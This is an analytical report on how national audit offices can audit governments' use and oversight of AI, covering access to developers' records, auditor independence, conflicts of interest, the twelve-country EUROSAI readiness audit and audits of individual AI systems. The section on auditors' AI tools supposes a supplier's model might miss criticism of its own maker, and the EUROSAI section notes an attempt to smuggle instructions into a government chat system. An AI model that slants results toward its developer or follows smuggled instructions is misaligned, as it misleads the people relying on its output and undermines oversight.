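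Intelligence activities are harder to audit. American auditors cannot sue for records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, so they depend on the agencies' cooperation. The Australian Act allows the rules to be modified for intelligence and security agencies. Audit offices could probably say least in public about an intelligence service's use of AI, even in a country where the law lets them see a good deal.

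### Models that companies own

Most frontier models belong to companies that national audit offices do not audit. A British auditor has no right to enter a developer's offices, and an American auditor could subpoena a developer's records only if a law or an agreement already gave the auditor access to them.

The Australian power is broader on paper. The Auditor-General can direct any "person" to produce documents for an audit, so a developer that has never sold anything to the government might have to answer questions in an audit of the department that deals with it. But the fine for refusing is 30 penalty units, roughly A$10,000 for an individual, which is too small to deter a large AI company. Most frontier developers are also based abroad, where an Australian order would be hard to enforce. The ANAO prefers to get information through cooperation and would probably hesitate to use this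 power against a developer.

A developer could also invite an audit. Australian law lets the Auditor-General arrange a performance audit with any person or body, for a fee. The compulsory powers do not apply to such audits, so the developer could decide what the auditors saw.

Auditors can more easily examine the public body that deals with a company than the company itself. In banking, American auditors already audit supervisors such as the Federal Reserve Board. Such an audit can show whether supervisors followed up on the problems they found at a bank, but it does not certify that the bank is sound.

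An AI institute would hold its agreements with developers, its test plans and results, and its correspondence about them. From these, auditors could establish:

- which models the institute asked to test, and which developers refused or delayed
- how long it had for each test before the model's release
- whether it told the developer and ministers about serious problems
- whether anyone checked that the developer had fixed them

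Auditors could not establish whether the developer had an undisclosed, more capable model, or whether the version it released was the one the institute had tested. They would also find it hard to judge whether the tests were good, which depends more on expertise than on access.

The audit would depend on what the institute wrote down. British auditors can see only documents that the audited body holds or controls. If a developer showed its safety results to the institute's staff on a screen and left no copy, the auditors could request only the staff's notes. They could fairly criticise the institute for keeping no proper record of an important meeting, but that would reveal nothing about the model.

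Developers might share less material if they expected auditors to read it, which is a serious worry for an institute that relies on their goodwill. Auditors' duties of secrecy should reassure developers somewhat. An Australian auditor who leaks audit information faces up to two years in prison, and American auditors face the same penalties as the staff of the agency that supplied the records. Developers may worry more about what a lawful report would reveal. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a sentence such as "one developer refused access twice" might identify the company to anyone who follows the industry.

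Auditors can normally see government records that are withheld from the public. The US audit office, for example, could request agencies' records of the government's new, largely confidential process for advanced AI, unless the President treated the work as foreign intelligence or another exception applied.

In the EU, the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models. The European Court of Auditors has a mandate to audit the Commission, but national audit offices do not. Finland's audit office, for example, could examine whether its own government had set up and funded the authorities that the AI Act requires, but it could not extend that audit to the largest developers.

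Auditors of a regulator can see the information it has collected, so a law that gives the regulator more power to collect information also gives its auditors more evidence. The Commission's auditors can check how it used the documents it may demand from developers, whereas the auditors of Britain's AI institute would see only what developers had chosen to share.

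## Whether audit offices would be independent enough

A minister who cannot refuse auditors a document may still be able to cut their budget or replace the head of their office. INTOSAI has tried to prevent this in two declarations. The *Lima Declaration of Guidelines on Auditing Precepts* (1977) calls for a country's constitution to set out how members of the audit office can be removed, for the office to have enough money to do its work, and for auditors' careers not to depend on the organisations they audit.

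INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* followed in 2007 and is more practical. Its eight principles cover the office's legal basis, mandate and access to evidence, the head's security of tenure, the right to report and publish, follow-up of recommendations, and control over money and staff. An office must not manage, or appear to manage, the bodies it audits, and its staff must not get too close to them.

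### The parts of independence and how many offices have them

A government that disliked an audit of its AI institute could replace the head of the audit office, cut its budget, steer the auditors towards another subject or keep the report from the public. The table shows the protections that offices reported against each of these actions in IDI's *Institutional Capacities* (2023), which covers 166 offices. These are IDI's latest worldwide figures. It planned to launch its next survey in 2026, according to its *Independent SAIs Work Stream Operational Plan 2026* (2025).

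| Part of independence | What INTOSAI expects | What offices reported in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment of the head | Conditions set in law | 92% have them |
| Removal of the head | Secure tenure and legal immunity | 80% have these protections in law |
| Budget | Enough money, and freedom to manage it | 53% have enough; 41% manage it with full freedom |
| Choice of audits | No outside direction | 15% had severe interference |
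| Publication | Freedom over content, timing and release | 66% are fully free to publish; 14% have no freedom to |

The figure for appointments is high partly because a law can set conditions and still leave the choice to the wrong people. The 2017 Open Budget Survey, which Guillán Montero and Le Blanc cite, used a stricter test and found that the appointment process ensured independence in 81 of 115 countries. In 92, the executive could not remove the head of the audit office on its own.

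Budgets are the weakest point in audit offices' independence. One survey found that in 74 per cent of cases the finance ministry settles the office's budget before parliament sees it, although the office audits that ministry too. In the same survey, 44 per cent of offices said the executive had interfered with their budget, for example by cutting the sum they had proposed or releasing the money late.

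Audit offices averaged 73 out of 100 on IDI's index, one point lower than in 2020, and the average has now fallen in three successive surveys. The World Bank's 2021 index is bleaker. According to INTOSAI Journal's *Inside INTOSAI*, only 19 of the 118 countries in it had high or very high independence, and 29 had low independence. OECD/IDI add that only 22 fully met the criteria for control over staffing. IDI's figures are self-reported, and an office under real pressure might hesitate to report it.

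Governments with the most specific AI commitments are mostly in rich countries, where audit offices are better protected. In high-income countries, 82 per cent of offices told IDI that the law protecting their independence was fully or mostly adequate, compared with 48 per cent in low-income countries. But even in high-income countries, only 53 per cent had full control of their budget. AI audits are likely to need expensive specialists, so a finance ministry could make them impractical by limiting an audit office's budget.

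A report also has to come out in time. OECD/IDI found that some offices must wait for a politician to put their finished reports before parliament. In Canada the Speaker must do this at once, or within 15 sitting days if the House is not in session. A year's delay would do more harm to an audit of how an AI institute tests frontier models than to an audit of school boilers, because the models it describes might no longer be in use.

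Since 2018 IDI has run a service for offices whose independence is under threat. It had opened 18 cases by the end of 2025, nine of them in INTOSAI's European region, where independence scores had been improving. European offices may just be more willing to complain. IDI's survey chapter reports seven or eight cases a year from 2021 to 2023, more than 18 in total, so the two counts must use different definitions of a case.

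In one of the better-documented disputes, the parliament of São Tomé and Príncipe, a small African island state, voted by 35 to 19 in August 2023 to change the law governing its audit office, a court of accounts. IDI and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) assessed what the change meant for the court's independence, and the IMF drew on the assessment when setting conditions for its support to the country. Outsiders don't have this leverage over governments that don't borrow from the IMF, including most of those with detailed AI commitments.

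Rich countries can also lawfully narrow external audit. The British government abolished the Audit Commission, which had assessed the performance of local authorities. It gave the National Audit Office jurisdiction over local finances but not the performance of local services.

Laws only partly protect an office's independence. When OECD/IDI asked 50 offices what strengthened their independence, 58 per cent of the answers concerned informal factors rather than legal ones. OECD/IDI also note that people who want to weaken an office often start by attacking its credibility. Technical errors in a prominent AI report would make that attack much easier.

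### Independence in the audits of the Sustainable Development Goals

Many audit offices expected audits of the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) to attract more political pressure than their usual work. Guillán Montero and Le Blanc conclude that the offices did these audits without compromising their independence or reputation. Both authors worked for UN DESA and drew largely on material from the offices. Their conclusion can be checked against four particular worries.

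IDI required the offices in its programme to consult people outside government, and some offices feared this would compromise their independence. An auditor who relied on a campaign group might appear to support its cause. Offices also found it hard to judge how much weight each group's claims deserved.

This probably did little to weaken the findings, since most of them rested on documents. For instance, the finding that Jamaica lacked data for 115 indicators did not depend on any campaigner's opinion. Auditors who had consulted nobody outside government would have relied more heavily on the ministries they were auditing. Some evidence also suggests that outside groups can improve an audit. IDI and UNDESA's *SAI contributions to the 2030 Agenda and the Sustainable Development Goals* (2018) reports that India's audit office published guidelines on social audits, in which citizens take part,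 and that these helped it find misappropriated funds. Checking claims against a second source, as auditors normally do, seems a sufficient safeguard.

**Straying into policy-making.** At a UN meeting in 2018, audit offices discussed Indonesian officials' complaint that their auditors were making policy. Participants replied that a preparedness audit comes at the start of the policy cycle, so its recommendations should inform the government's plans, and that offices should explain this to governments in advance. They thereby answered the objection about timing but conceded that the auditors were helping to shape policy.

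The threat to independence comes later, when an office has to report on something it recommended. An office that called for a new committee may be slow to conclude that the committee is useless. Most of the SDG recommendations were too general for this to matter much, because an office has little to defend in having asked for clearer responsibilities. Indonesia's office was more exposed because it planned to revisit its own advice in updates every six months. According to UN DESA, the Indonesian government later asked the office to evaluate how the government had prepared its voluntary national review. The officials' objection had presumably faded by then, though a government also benefits when its auditors are seen to approve its reporting.

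**Guidance from a UN body.** UN DESA promotes the Sustainable Development Goals and helped write the questions that auditors asked about them. Asking how far a government has adapted the 2030 Agenda to its own circumstances assumes that it should. But performance auditors take the objective as given anyway, and the governments had adopted the Agenda themselves. Each office also chose its own detailed criteria and signed its own report.

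Guillán Montero and Le Blanc argue that international standards gave the audits an outside check, which made them more credible at home. They also warn that too much international influence could make the audits look "imposed from above". UN DESA's role probably had little effect on what the auditors found in any one country. It matters more for the evaluation of the whole exercise, because the department helped design the audits and later judged how much good they had done.

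**Seats on government committees** were the most serious of the four. The Maldives' audit office joined the government's technical committee for Goal 16, which covers public institutions. Kuwait's office became an observer on the national steering committee. Brazil's office joined the national commission for the goals, contributed to the government's 2017 review for the UN, and travelled to the UN with the official delegation in 2017 and 2018.

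The Mexico Declaration warns audit offices against even appearing to manage what they audit. According to IDI and UNDESA, Brazil's office kept its independence because it made a substantive contribution without having to vouch for the government's data. Its audit does not look lenient, since it reported weaknesses in strategy, coordination and monitoring. But the published report would not show whether auditors had toned down a finding.

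An auditor who sits on a commission as an observer, without voting or drafting, poses little risk to the audit office's independence. A member who helps to choose the commission's indicators could not credibly audit them afterwards, and assigning a different team would not help much when the seat belongs to the whole office. Auditors could instead appear before such committees as witnesses, so that the committees could use their findings without involving them in decisions.

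Some offices were also uneasy that their findings differed from what their governments told the UN, and they discussed ways to narrow the gap, such as seeing the government's draft. Seeing a draft helps auditors correct errors in it. But an office trying to close the gap might drop a true finding, so Guillán Montero and Le Blanc advise care.

### Conflicts of interest in AI audits

An audit office that examines AI may need guidance, tools and people that are in short supply, and it may get them from the bodies it audits.

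**Auditing against its own guidance.** The US audit office has a framework for auditing AI, and other offices also issue guides to good management. OECD/IDI's examples include South Africa's guides to preventive controls. Such guidance lets agencies know, before they build anything, what auditors will look for, but it may turn out to be wrong.

Suppose an audit office advises agencies to check the error rate of any fraud-detection tool once a year. A benefits agency does so every December, but in March the supplier updates the tool, which then wrongly flags 900 honest claimants before the next check. The agency followed the guidance, so to report honestly, the office would have to blame its own advice. It would be tempted instead to criticize the agency for something else or to report that the agency had complied.

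The usual safeguards are to keep guidance general, to give no advice on particular systems, and to have separate teams write the guidance and do the audits. These work well enough while the guidance is sound, but separate teams are a weak protection against flawed guidance because the same head is responsible for both. Another country's audit office could review the guidance every year or two, and auditors could examine what happened to claimants as well as whether the agency had done its checks. With both measures in place, the conflict of interest is tolerable. An office that had advised the agency on where to set the tool's threshold would have a much more serious conflict and should leave that audit to someone else.

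**Using a supplier's AI tools.** IDI (2025) plans to help offices use AI in their audits and audit AI systems in 2026. An office that does both could easily end up using a company's model to examine a system built on that model.

Suppose auditors use the model to search 40,000 documents about such a system for mentions of faults, and it flags 200. It might have missed others because it is worse at recognising criticism of its own maker, even if nobody intended this. The supplier might also hold the auditors' working papers on its servers, including evidence about its own product. And an office that had built its methods around one company's tools could become reluctant to offend that company.

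Audit offices normally guard against errors by having a person check the tool's output, and against leaks through confidentiality terms in the contract. Checking the 200 flagged documents would reveal false alarms, but not what the model had missed among the other 39,800. If the auditors read a random 300 of those and found nothing relevant, they could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the rest were relevant, which could still be nearly 400 documents.

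A better safeguard is to repeat the search with a competitor's model and with an ordinary keyword search, then read everything that any of them finds. The competitor's model has no obvious reason to be biased towards the first company. An office could also run a model on its own computers, so that no supplier sees the papers. These steps are cheap and probably enough for searching documents. They would not be enough for judging whether the supplier's safety tests were adequate, because two models can agree and both be wrong. Auditors should make that judgement themselves or get it from an independent expert.

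Borrowing experts from the government's AI institute creates the conflict of interest that is hardest to manage. An audit office might have four AI specialists, three of them on loan from the institute. The arrangement could work well for audits of a hospital system or a benefits tool, but cause problems when parliament asks whether the institute's own tests of frontier models are any good. One of the three may have designed some of those tests, and another may hope to return to the institute with a promotion. The institute's director could also end the loans at any time, which would halt the office's other AI audits.

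Audit offices usually ask each specialist to declare any interests and keep them off audits of their home organisation, often for a year or more after they leave it. INTOSAI's standards also require evidence that an expert is independent. These rules remove the individuals' conflicts, but one specialist still has to judge the work of a whole institute, and the office still depends on the director's goodwill. Staff on loan also plainly depend on an audited body for their careers, which the Lima Declaration says auditors should not do.

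So the usual safeguard is not enough here. The office could limit staff on loan from any one body to a minority of its specialists and fix the length of each loan in writing, so that the director could not recall people during an awkward audit. To audit the institute, it could borrow specialists from a foreign audit office or a university. Foreign AI institutes have the right skills, but they may work closely with the domestic institute and share its methods. The audit report should also disclose that the office has borrowed staff from the institute, since readers cannot allow for a connection they do not know about.

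If an audit office could not find independent specialists, it could still audit the parts of the institute's work that don't need them, such as whether the institute passed on its warnings. Its report would have to state that the office had not assessed the quality of the institute's tests.

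## The twelve-country audit of government readiness for AI

On 30 March 2026 twelve audit offices published a joint audit of how ready their governments were for artificial intelligence. It is the closest counterpart to the preparedness audits of the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). All twelve offices belong to EUROSAI, the European regional body of audit offices. Eight are from EU countries (France, Italy, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and the three Baltic states), and the others are from Albania, Israel, North Macedonia and Switzerland. Israel's office led the work, and its head, the State Comptroller of Israel (2026), expects other auditors and policymakers to use the report as a reference.

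The audit examined how ready governments were to use AI in their own work. It is therefore relevant to commitments like the American and Australian rules for government AI, but has little bearing on promises to oversee the developers of frontier models. In this parallel audit, each office examined its own government, and the coordinators then combined the answers.

### A vote, nine topics and 92 questions

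In May 2024 the offices drew up possible topics, and each voted on an online form for those it considered most important. According to EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), the joint report, nine topics emerged:

- the national AI plan, the AI budget and regulatory guidelines
- computing infrastructure, data and information security
- government AI projects, skilled staff and software that handles the national language

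Language software may look out of place, but most of these administrations work in a language other than English.

The project team then expanded the topics into 92 questions, each asking for a yes or no, a number or a written answer. The team sorted the offices' written answers into common categories and counted the countries in each. For example, six countries described how they dealt with bias and discrimination, and three of them fell into a category that covers impact assessments, periodic audits and maturity models, which grade how advanced an organisation's practices are. This sorting lets readers compare twelve very different administrations, but a country that requires an impact assessment may count the same as one that only grades itself.

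The offices met ten times, partly to hear lectures from researchers, market analysts and the consultancy that produces an index of government AI readiness. They uploaded their findings between December 2024 and October 2025 and commented on a full draft in January 2026.

### Principles without tests

EUROSAI gives most of its results as percentages. The table converts the main ones into numbers of countries.

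| Question | Yes | Countries that answered |
|---|---|---|
| Does a dedicated body oversee AI rules? | 9 | 9 |
| Has the government published AI guidelines? | 5 | 10 |
| Do guidelines or regulations address bias, discrimination and privacy in AI? | 6 | 8 |
| Must developers of AI for public use do a bias audit before deployment? | 2 | 9 |
| Are there mandatory cybersecurity protocols and training for staff on AI projects? | 3 | 10 |
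| Do any policies or regulations specifically address data privacy in AI? | 4 | 10 |
| Has the government surveyed AI use across its sectors? | 5 | 10 |
| Is there a specific AI budget? | 5 | 11 |
| Does industry lack AI experts? | 9 | 9 |

All nine countries that answered had put somebody in charge of AI rules, but only five of ten had published any guidelines. Six of eight had guidance on ethical concerns, but only two of nine required a bias audit, which checks whether a system treats some groups worse than others.

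EUROSAI concludes that ethics often remains a "principles-level commitment without consistent, testable assurance". A ministry could tell its agencies that AI must not discriminate, and a benefits agency could agree but still deploy a fraud tool that nobody had tested on any group of claimants. Unless a law required a test, an auditor could not report that a required document was missing.

The national reports support this conclusion. For *Management of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2025), the National Audit Office of Lithuania surveyed 163 public bodies and looked more closely at 22 that were running AI projects. Eighteen of the 22 did not identify or assess the risks of AI. None had carried out an impact assessment or made a plan to reduce the risks. The bodies told the auditors that the risks mattered but that they had no method for managing them.

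In Estonia, 20 of the 48 organisations that answered the audit office's survey had built AI systems. Asked how they made sure these worked correctly, 18 said they collected feedback from users and 17 had a person check the results. Only six used independent testing and four did regular audits. Feedback is a weak substitute for testing because it comes after deployment, and claimants who don't know that software flagged them can't complain about it.

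All nine countries that answered the question about experts reported a shortage, but that question concerned industry. For government, the better evidence is that 11 of the 12 countries named a lack of skilled people as a barrier to using AI, more than named any other barrier. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* mentions a shortage of "smart" customers, people who know enough about AI to help develop a system for their organisation.

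### How much weight the answers can bear

Not every country answered both questions, so the comparison between ethics guidance and bias audits covers two slightly different groups. Even under the least favourable assumptions, guidance would be more common than required bias audits, though only just. Six of the 12 countries would have guidance if none of the four that gave no answer had any, and five would require bias audits if all three that gave no answer did.

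The "yes" answers are harder to interpret. In the eight EU countries, data protection law already covers personal data in AI systems. An office there could have answered yes to the question about guidance because of that law, or no because its government had issued nothing specific to AI. The cybersecurity question covers both protocols and training, so a country with only one could not answer accurately.

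The unanimous result on responsible bodies may also overstate some governments' readiness. In May 2025, Lithuania's parliament was still considering the draft laws that would appoint the country's authorities under the EU's AI Act. North Macedonia's auditors reported that their country had no comprehensive legal framework for public-sector AI projects. If either country was among the nine, a ministry with AI in its portfolio apparently counted as a responsible body.

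Some results may reflect the auditors' own ideas rather than what governments are doing, because one question asks how a government "can" promote public trust in AI. EUROSAI nevertheless treats the answers as evidence of how governments are pursuing trust.

Fourteen of the audit's questions begin with "How many", and the published comparative chapters contain no figure for ten of them. One of the ten asked how many government AI projects had undergone a formal assessment of ethical risks, which would have shown whether anybody was applying the guidance. Agencies also disagree about what to count. Estonia's ministry listed 130 AI systems in the public sector, but specialists told the auditors that several of them were not AI, and the list had not changed for two or three years. Latvia's auditors found that their country had no common understanding of what counts as AI.

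Seven of nine countries reported that AI had made government more productive, but EUROSAI also found that only 44 per cent of countries had any mechanism for evaluating AI projects. Some of the gains may be real, since machine translation plainly saves time, but a ministry that has never measured its productivity has little basis for reporting an increase.

The audit's arithmetic contains small slips. One set of percentages on ethical compliance is based on seven respondents but is labelled as eight, possibly because one country's answer matched no category. A bigger problem arises when others repeat the percentages, which can hide how few countries answered. The National Audit Office of Lithuania's press release *International audit* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of countries cite data leakage as the main threat, a figure that represents six of seven countries.

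Readers can trace the answers back to a national report for only about half the countries. EUROSAI appends reports or summaries from Estonia, France, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania and North Macedonia, plus a two-page Swiss summary. It includes nothing from Albania, Italy, Poland, Romania or Slovakia. The appended reports also differ in kind. Lithuania's is an audit under international standards, while Latvia's is a review that deliberately offers no conclusions or recommendations. EUROSAI claims neither reasonable nor limited assurance for the audit as a whole.

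The joint report also does not name the countries behind most of its results on safeguards. A member of parliament in Bucharest or Warsaw cannot learn from it whether their government requires bias audits, and so cannot ask the minister why not. Naming countries would have done the offices little harm, because most of the questions concern public rules.

### What the questions leave out

EUROSAI prints all 92 questions in an appendix. None mentions frontier models, catastrophic harm, biological or chemical weapons, or AI that evades human control. None asks whether the government has an AI institute or oversees the companies that build the most capable models. The EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, but no question asks what any of these governments has done about it.

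Only the question about bias audits directly concerns a check before deployment. The list has no question about testing a system for accuracy or security, or retesting it after the supplier updates it. Answers to a more general question suggest that this is a real gap. Asked what indicators governments use to judge AI projects, five of six countries named productivity or the use of resources, two named accuracy and one named security.

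One question was how many cybersecurity incidents involving government AI projects had been reported in the past year. Five of the six countries that answered reported none. The sixth reported that a chat system could be overloaded and that someone had tried to smuggle instructions into it. Its developers fixed the problems before the system went into use. The zeros are hard to interpret because a government that does not know where it uses AI will probably miss some incidents. In Lithuania, none of the 13 ministries that replied to the auditors collected data on AI in their own systems.

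The offices did not ask about any other kind of incident, such as wrong decisions, complaints, or systems that an agency had to withdraw. If an AI system wrongly refused someone a benefit, the auditors would learn of it only through a question about litigation, and only if that person had sued. Only one country reported any lawsuits over AI.

These gaps follow from the audit's purpose. The offices accepted the governments' aim of using more AI, as performance auditors normally do, and asked what stood in the way. Estonia's overview, for example, lists difficulty with data protection rules among the obstacles to building AI systems. An audit of safety commitments would treat the same rules as safeguards and check whether agencies obeyed them. The Estonian auditors did recommend guidance and training to help agencies comply, and did not call for weaker rules.

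The method could have handled questions about severe risk. For example, the auditors could have asked whether agencies must tell anyone when an AI system causes serious harm, a yes-or-no question that takes no more technical knowledge to answer than the one about bias audits. EUROSAI does not list the topics that lost the vote, so it is unclear whether the offices considered severe risks and preferred other topics or never raised them.

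### Next to the SDG audits

Both exercises gave many offices a shared set of questions about plans, money, responsibilities and monitoring across a whole government, and both found monitoring weak. They differ most in their criteria. The SDG auditors could cite a text that every government had adopted, whereas the AI auditors wrote their own questions. Some of these questions rest on shared texts, such as the AI Act and the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but a government without compulsory bias audits can object that it never promised any. Latin American auditors risked the same objection when they graded governments on risk management.

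Lithuania's auditors faced a similar objection. They compared the 22 bodies with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and found that the bodies did not apply its controls on data. Some bodies replied that they saw no need to, and others said that existing legislation already governed them.

Israel's auditors had firmer criteria because they could use the government's own targets. In August 2021 the government had approved about 550 million shekels for AI, to be spent by the end of 2023. By then, agencies had signed agreements for about 220 million. For high-performance computing, they had signed agreements for 30 million out of 270 million. The money was meant to promote AI, but auditors could examine a budget for testing AI systems in the same way.

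The AI audit also had less quality control than the SDG programme, which had an outside review of each national audit. EUROSAI describes meetings, lectures and comments on the joint draft, but no such reviews. This may partly explain why the national reports are so uneven, although established offices such as France's needed less help than the beginners in the SDG programme.

### What governments did with the findings

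The clearest response came from Lithuania, where the audit office made recommendations to two ministries in May 2025. By April 2026 the government had drawn up a plan to expand computing capacity for AI, set up monitoring of its projects on Lithuanian-language resources, and begun training public employees. It plans to set strategic objectives for AI and prepare guidance on method by 2027.

The recommendation closest to safety is among the slowest to be carried out. The auditors asked the defence ministry to change the cybersecurity rules so that public bodies would count AI among the threats they assess, and the government has scheduled this change for 2028 to 2030, along with other measures. The economy ministry told the auditors that it wanted to avoid over-regulation and planned to put into national law only what the AI Act requires. The government's first completed measures are thus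 mainly about building up AI, though writing a plan for computing capacity may also be quicker than changing the rules for every public body.

Latvia and Estonia have no comparable list. Latvia's review contained no recommendations, so the government had nothing to accept or reject. The State Audit Office of Latvia's *The public sector of Latvia faces similar challenges in implementing artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions no government response, and neither does the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Parallel audit of 12 countries on the implementation of artificial intelligence solutions* (2026). Each office told the public that its country was roughly level with the others.

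That message could easily reassure a government that ought to be worried, because being level with the other countries is no achievement if nearly all of them neglect testing. It is also in tension with Latvia's own review a year earlier, which warned that the country ranked below Estonia and Lithuania in international comparisons, including those on AI, and that the gap was growing.

### Out of date on arrival?

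The joint audit took 22 months from the first meeting to publication, and some of its material predates that meeting. Israel's auditors finished their fieldwork in March 2024, two months before the meeting, and one of the two French reports dates from April 2023. Estonia's auditors completed their overview in December 2024. EUROSAI used 2024 editions of international rankings although newer ones had appeared. Lithuania's office had expected the joint results in September 2025, six months before they came out.

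The French reports show how much can change in that time. France announced the second phase of its AI strategy in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, and later had to move money into generative AI, which the plan had not anticipated. Auditors who had spent two years checking the plan against its original priorities would have reported accurately on a policy the government had already dropped.

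The usual reply is that government institutions change much more slowly than AI models, so a finding that nobody is in charge can stay true for years. The same French reports support this. In 2023 the Cour des comptes found that nobody published an annual report on the AI strategy and that its central coordination was at risk of breaking down. In November 2025 it found that the governance of AI policy had improved somewhat but was still complex, and it called for a new general secretariat to strengthen oversight. Lithuania drafted an AI strategy in 2019, never adopted it, and in 2026 was still planning to set its strategic objectives.

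The reply holds for most of what the twelve offices asked, such as whether a responsible body, a budget or a required check exists, but not for counts of AI systems, incidents or popular tools. Legal deadlines can also move. The Estonian overview gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's rules for new high-risk systems, but the EU has since postponed many of those rules. Twenty-two months would be far too long for findings about how well a government had tested particular frontier models.

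Much of the delay came from combining twelve offices' work, which did not hold up the national reports. Israel published its report in November 2024, and Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania published theirs in May 2025, so Lithuania's ministries had the recommendations more than ten months before the joint report appeared. Offices that audit AI commitments together could plan to publish national findings as soon as they are ready and the comparison later. They should also date each answer. The joint report does not, so a reader cannot tell whether the five governments without published guidelines lacked them in late 2024 or in the autumn of 2025.

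## Audits of particular departments and AI systems

Several audit offices have examined their own government's AI more closely than the twelve-country audit did. Australian auditors read a tax agency's emails and compared its design documents with the sign-off sheets. Ontario's auditors reviewed the results of tests on twenty AI products. Other offices relied mainly on surveys, which cover more of the government but depend on what officials know and are willing to report.

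### Surveys in Britain and the Netherlands

One aim of Britain's 2021 National AI Strategy was for the public sector to set an example in the safe and ethical use of AI. Auditors could hardly measure whether it had, so for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) the National Audit Office asked whether anyone was responsible for meeting the aim, much as preparedness auditors did with the vaguer SDG targets. It found no clear accountability, no implementation plan and no measures of progress. In March 2022 the government had disbanded the group that oversaw the strategy, and it did not set up a new board until October 2023.

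The auditors also surveyed 89 public bodies in autumn 2023, and 87 replied. Of these, 32 were using AI, with 74 uses between them. Only 15 of the 32 had a process for managing AI risks, and 15 kept no register of their AI uses. Bodies without a register had to count their uses without one, so the total of 74 may well be too low.

According to the appendix to *Use of artificial intelligence in government*, nobody independently verified the answers. The auditors did four case studies, including ones on the Ministry of Justice and the Department for Work and Pensions, but did not audit any individual use of AI. They also left out civil servants' own use of public chatbots, a practice that auditors in Ontario later found to be widespread there.

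The office recommended that the government review how well departments were complying with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which they publish records of the algorithmic tools they use. The government had announced in February 2024 that the standard would become compulsory for departments. By January 2025 they had published only 33 records, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025). Public bodies had reported 74 uses of AI in a survey more than a year earlier. The standard and the survey do not cover exactly the same bodies or tools, so the comparison is rough, but departments were clearly behind.

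The committee told the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to report back within six months on compliance with the standard and on its stricter spending controls for high-risk AI. It also made recommendations on outdated computer systems, purchasing and skills, and many of these are behind schedule. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), which summarises the department's letter of May 2026, covers six recommendations. The department had postponed the deadlines for five of them by between six months and most of a year.

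It counted the sixth, on the shortage of digital skills, as completed, but the committee wrote again about it in June. Mian (2026), the department's most senior official, replied that digital specialists should make up 10 per cent of the civil service by 2030, up from about 5 per cent now. Mian also conceded that the government has no clear forecast of its demand for AI skills, so it is hard to tell whether 10 per cent is enough. More than two years after the audit, parliament was still pressing the department about it, but much of what parliament had obtained was new target dates.

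The government still cannot say how much AI it uses. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* states that no single compulsory mechanism counts every AI tool in operation. Meanwhile, Yvonne Gallagher's *AI only works well if the foundations are strong* (2026) describes AI as becoming part of normal business in government. In May 2026 the National Audit Office published its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), which advises departments' own audit committees on what to consider when they oversee AI. *The NAO's AI Strategy* goes further and commits the office to providing independent assurance over the use of AI in public services. That would be an advance on the survey if it includes audits of individual systems.

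The Netherlands Court of Audit did a similar exercise for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), in which 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used, 167 of them experimental. For more than half of the systems, the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. Only 5 per cent of the 433 systems, or about 22, appeared in the government's public register of algorithms.

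The Dutch auditors also concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, presumably because the EU's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to high-risk systems. As with American agencies' lists of high-impact AI, a survey cannot show whether the systems were classified correctly, so auditors have to examine the systems themselves.

### Federal requirements in the United States

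American auditors have had more definite rules to work with. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) checked agencies against the AI requirements in federal law and guidance and found that the government had not met all of them. There was no government-wide guidance on how agencies should acquire and use AI, so agencies could not manage it consistently. The Office of Management and Budget has since issued such guidance.

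By July 2025, GAO had counted 94 AI requirements with government-wide effect and ten executive branch bodies with a role in oversight or advice. This gives auditors plenty of criteria, but they would learn little about safety from checking some of them. For example, one requires the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to create an AI centre of excellence. An auditor could easily confirm that the centre exists, but the AI used elsewhere might be no safer as a result.

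Auditors can also examine whether the rules themselves are adequate. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* reports that GAO found OMB's guidance did not fully address the privacy risks and challenges of AI. An agency could therefore follow the guidance fully and still handle personal data badly. This sort of finding comes close to policy-making, but protecting privacy is already an aim of federal policy, so the auditors were judging how well the guidance served that aim.

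In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), some officials told auditors that, when buying AI, they had found it difficult to get data scientists and other technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals. Agencies also did not regularly collect and share lessons from past purchases. If nobody at an agency could judge a contractor's proposal, later auditors probably won't find much evidence in the contract file about whether the system works.

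These reports all came out before or very soon after the 3 April 2026 deadline for high-impact AI, so none of them could establish whether agencies had met it.

### Fourteen models at the Australian tax office

In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office published an audit of how the Australian Taxation Office governs its AI. In May 2024 the tax office was using 43 AI models of its own. They help staff decide, for example, which tax returns to check, and none makes a decision entirely by itself.

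The auditors asked whether the tax office had effective arrangements for governing AI and for building and monitoring models. They defined "effective" using Australia's AI ethics principles, a national framework for AI assurance, and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that Lithuania's auditors also used. They also used the tax office's own rules, which were the hardest criteria for it to dispute.

Those rules required a data ethics assessment for AI models. In August 2024, 32 of the 43 models (74 per cent) did not have a completed one. Two months earlier, only four of the 14 newest models had lacked one, so nearly all of the 29 older models must have been running without an assessment. This suggests that the tax office had begun to apply the requirement to new models but not to older ones.

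The auditors looked closely at the 14 newest models, which the tax office had put into use between July 2023 and May 2024. The table shows how many models they found each kind of evidence for.

| What the auditors looked for | Models out of 14 |
|---|---|
| A clearly defined business problem | 12 |
| Consideration of risks | 12 |
| A legal assessment | 11 |
| A data ethics assessment | 10 |
| Emails showing peer review and testing during development | 6 |
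| An assessment of bias and fairness during development | 0 |
| Continuing monitoring of performance after deployment | 0 |

The zeros mean that the tax office could produce no evidence that anyone had checked whether the models were biased or had got worse, so it had no good grounds for telling taxpayers that the models were fair. They do not mean that the models had either problem.

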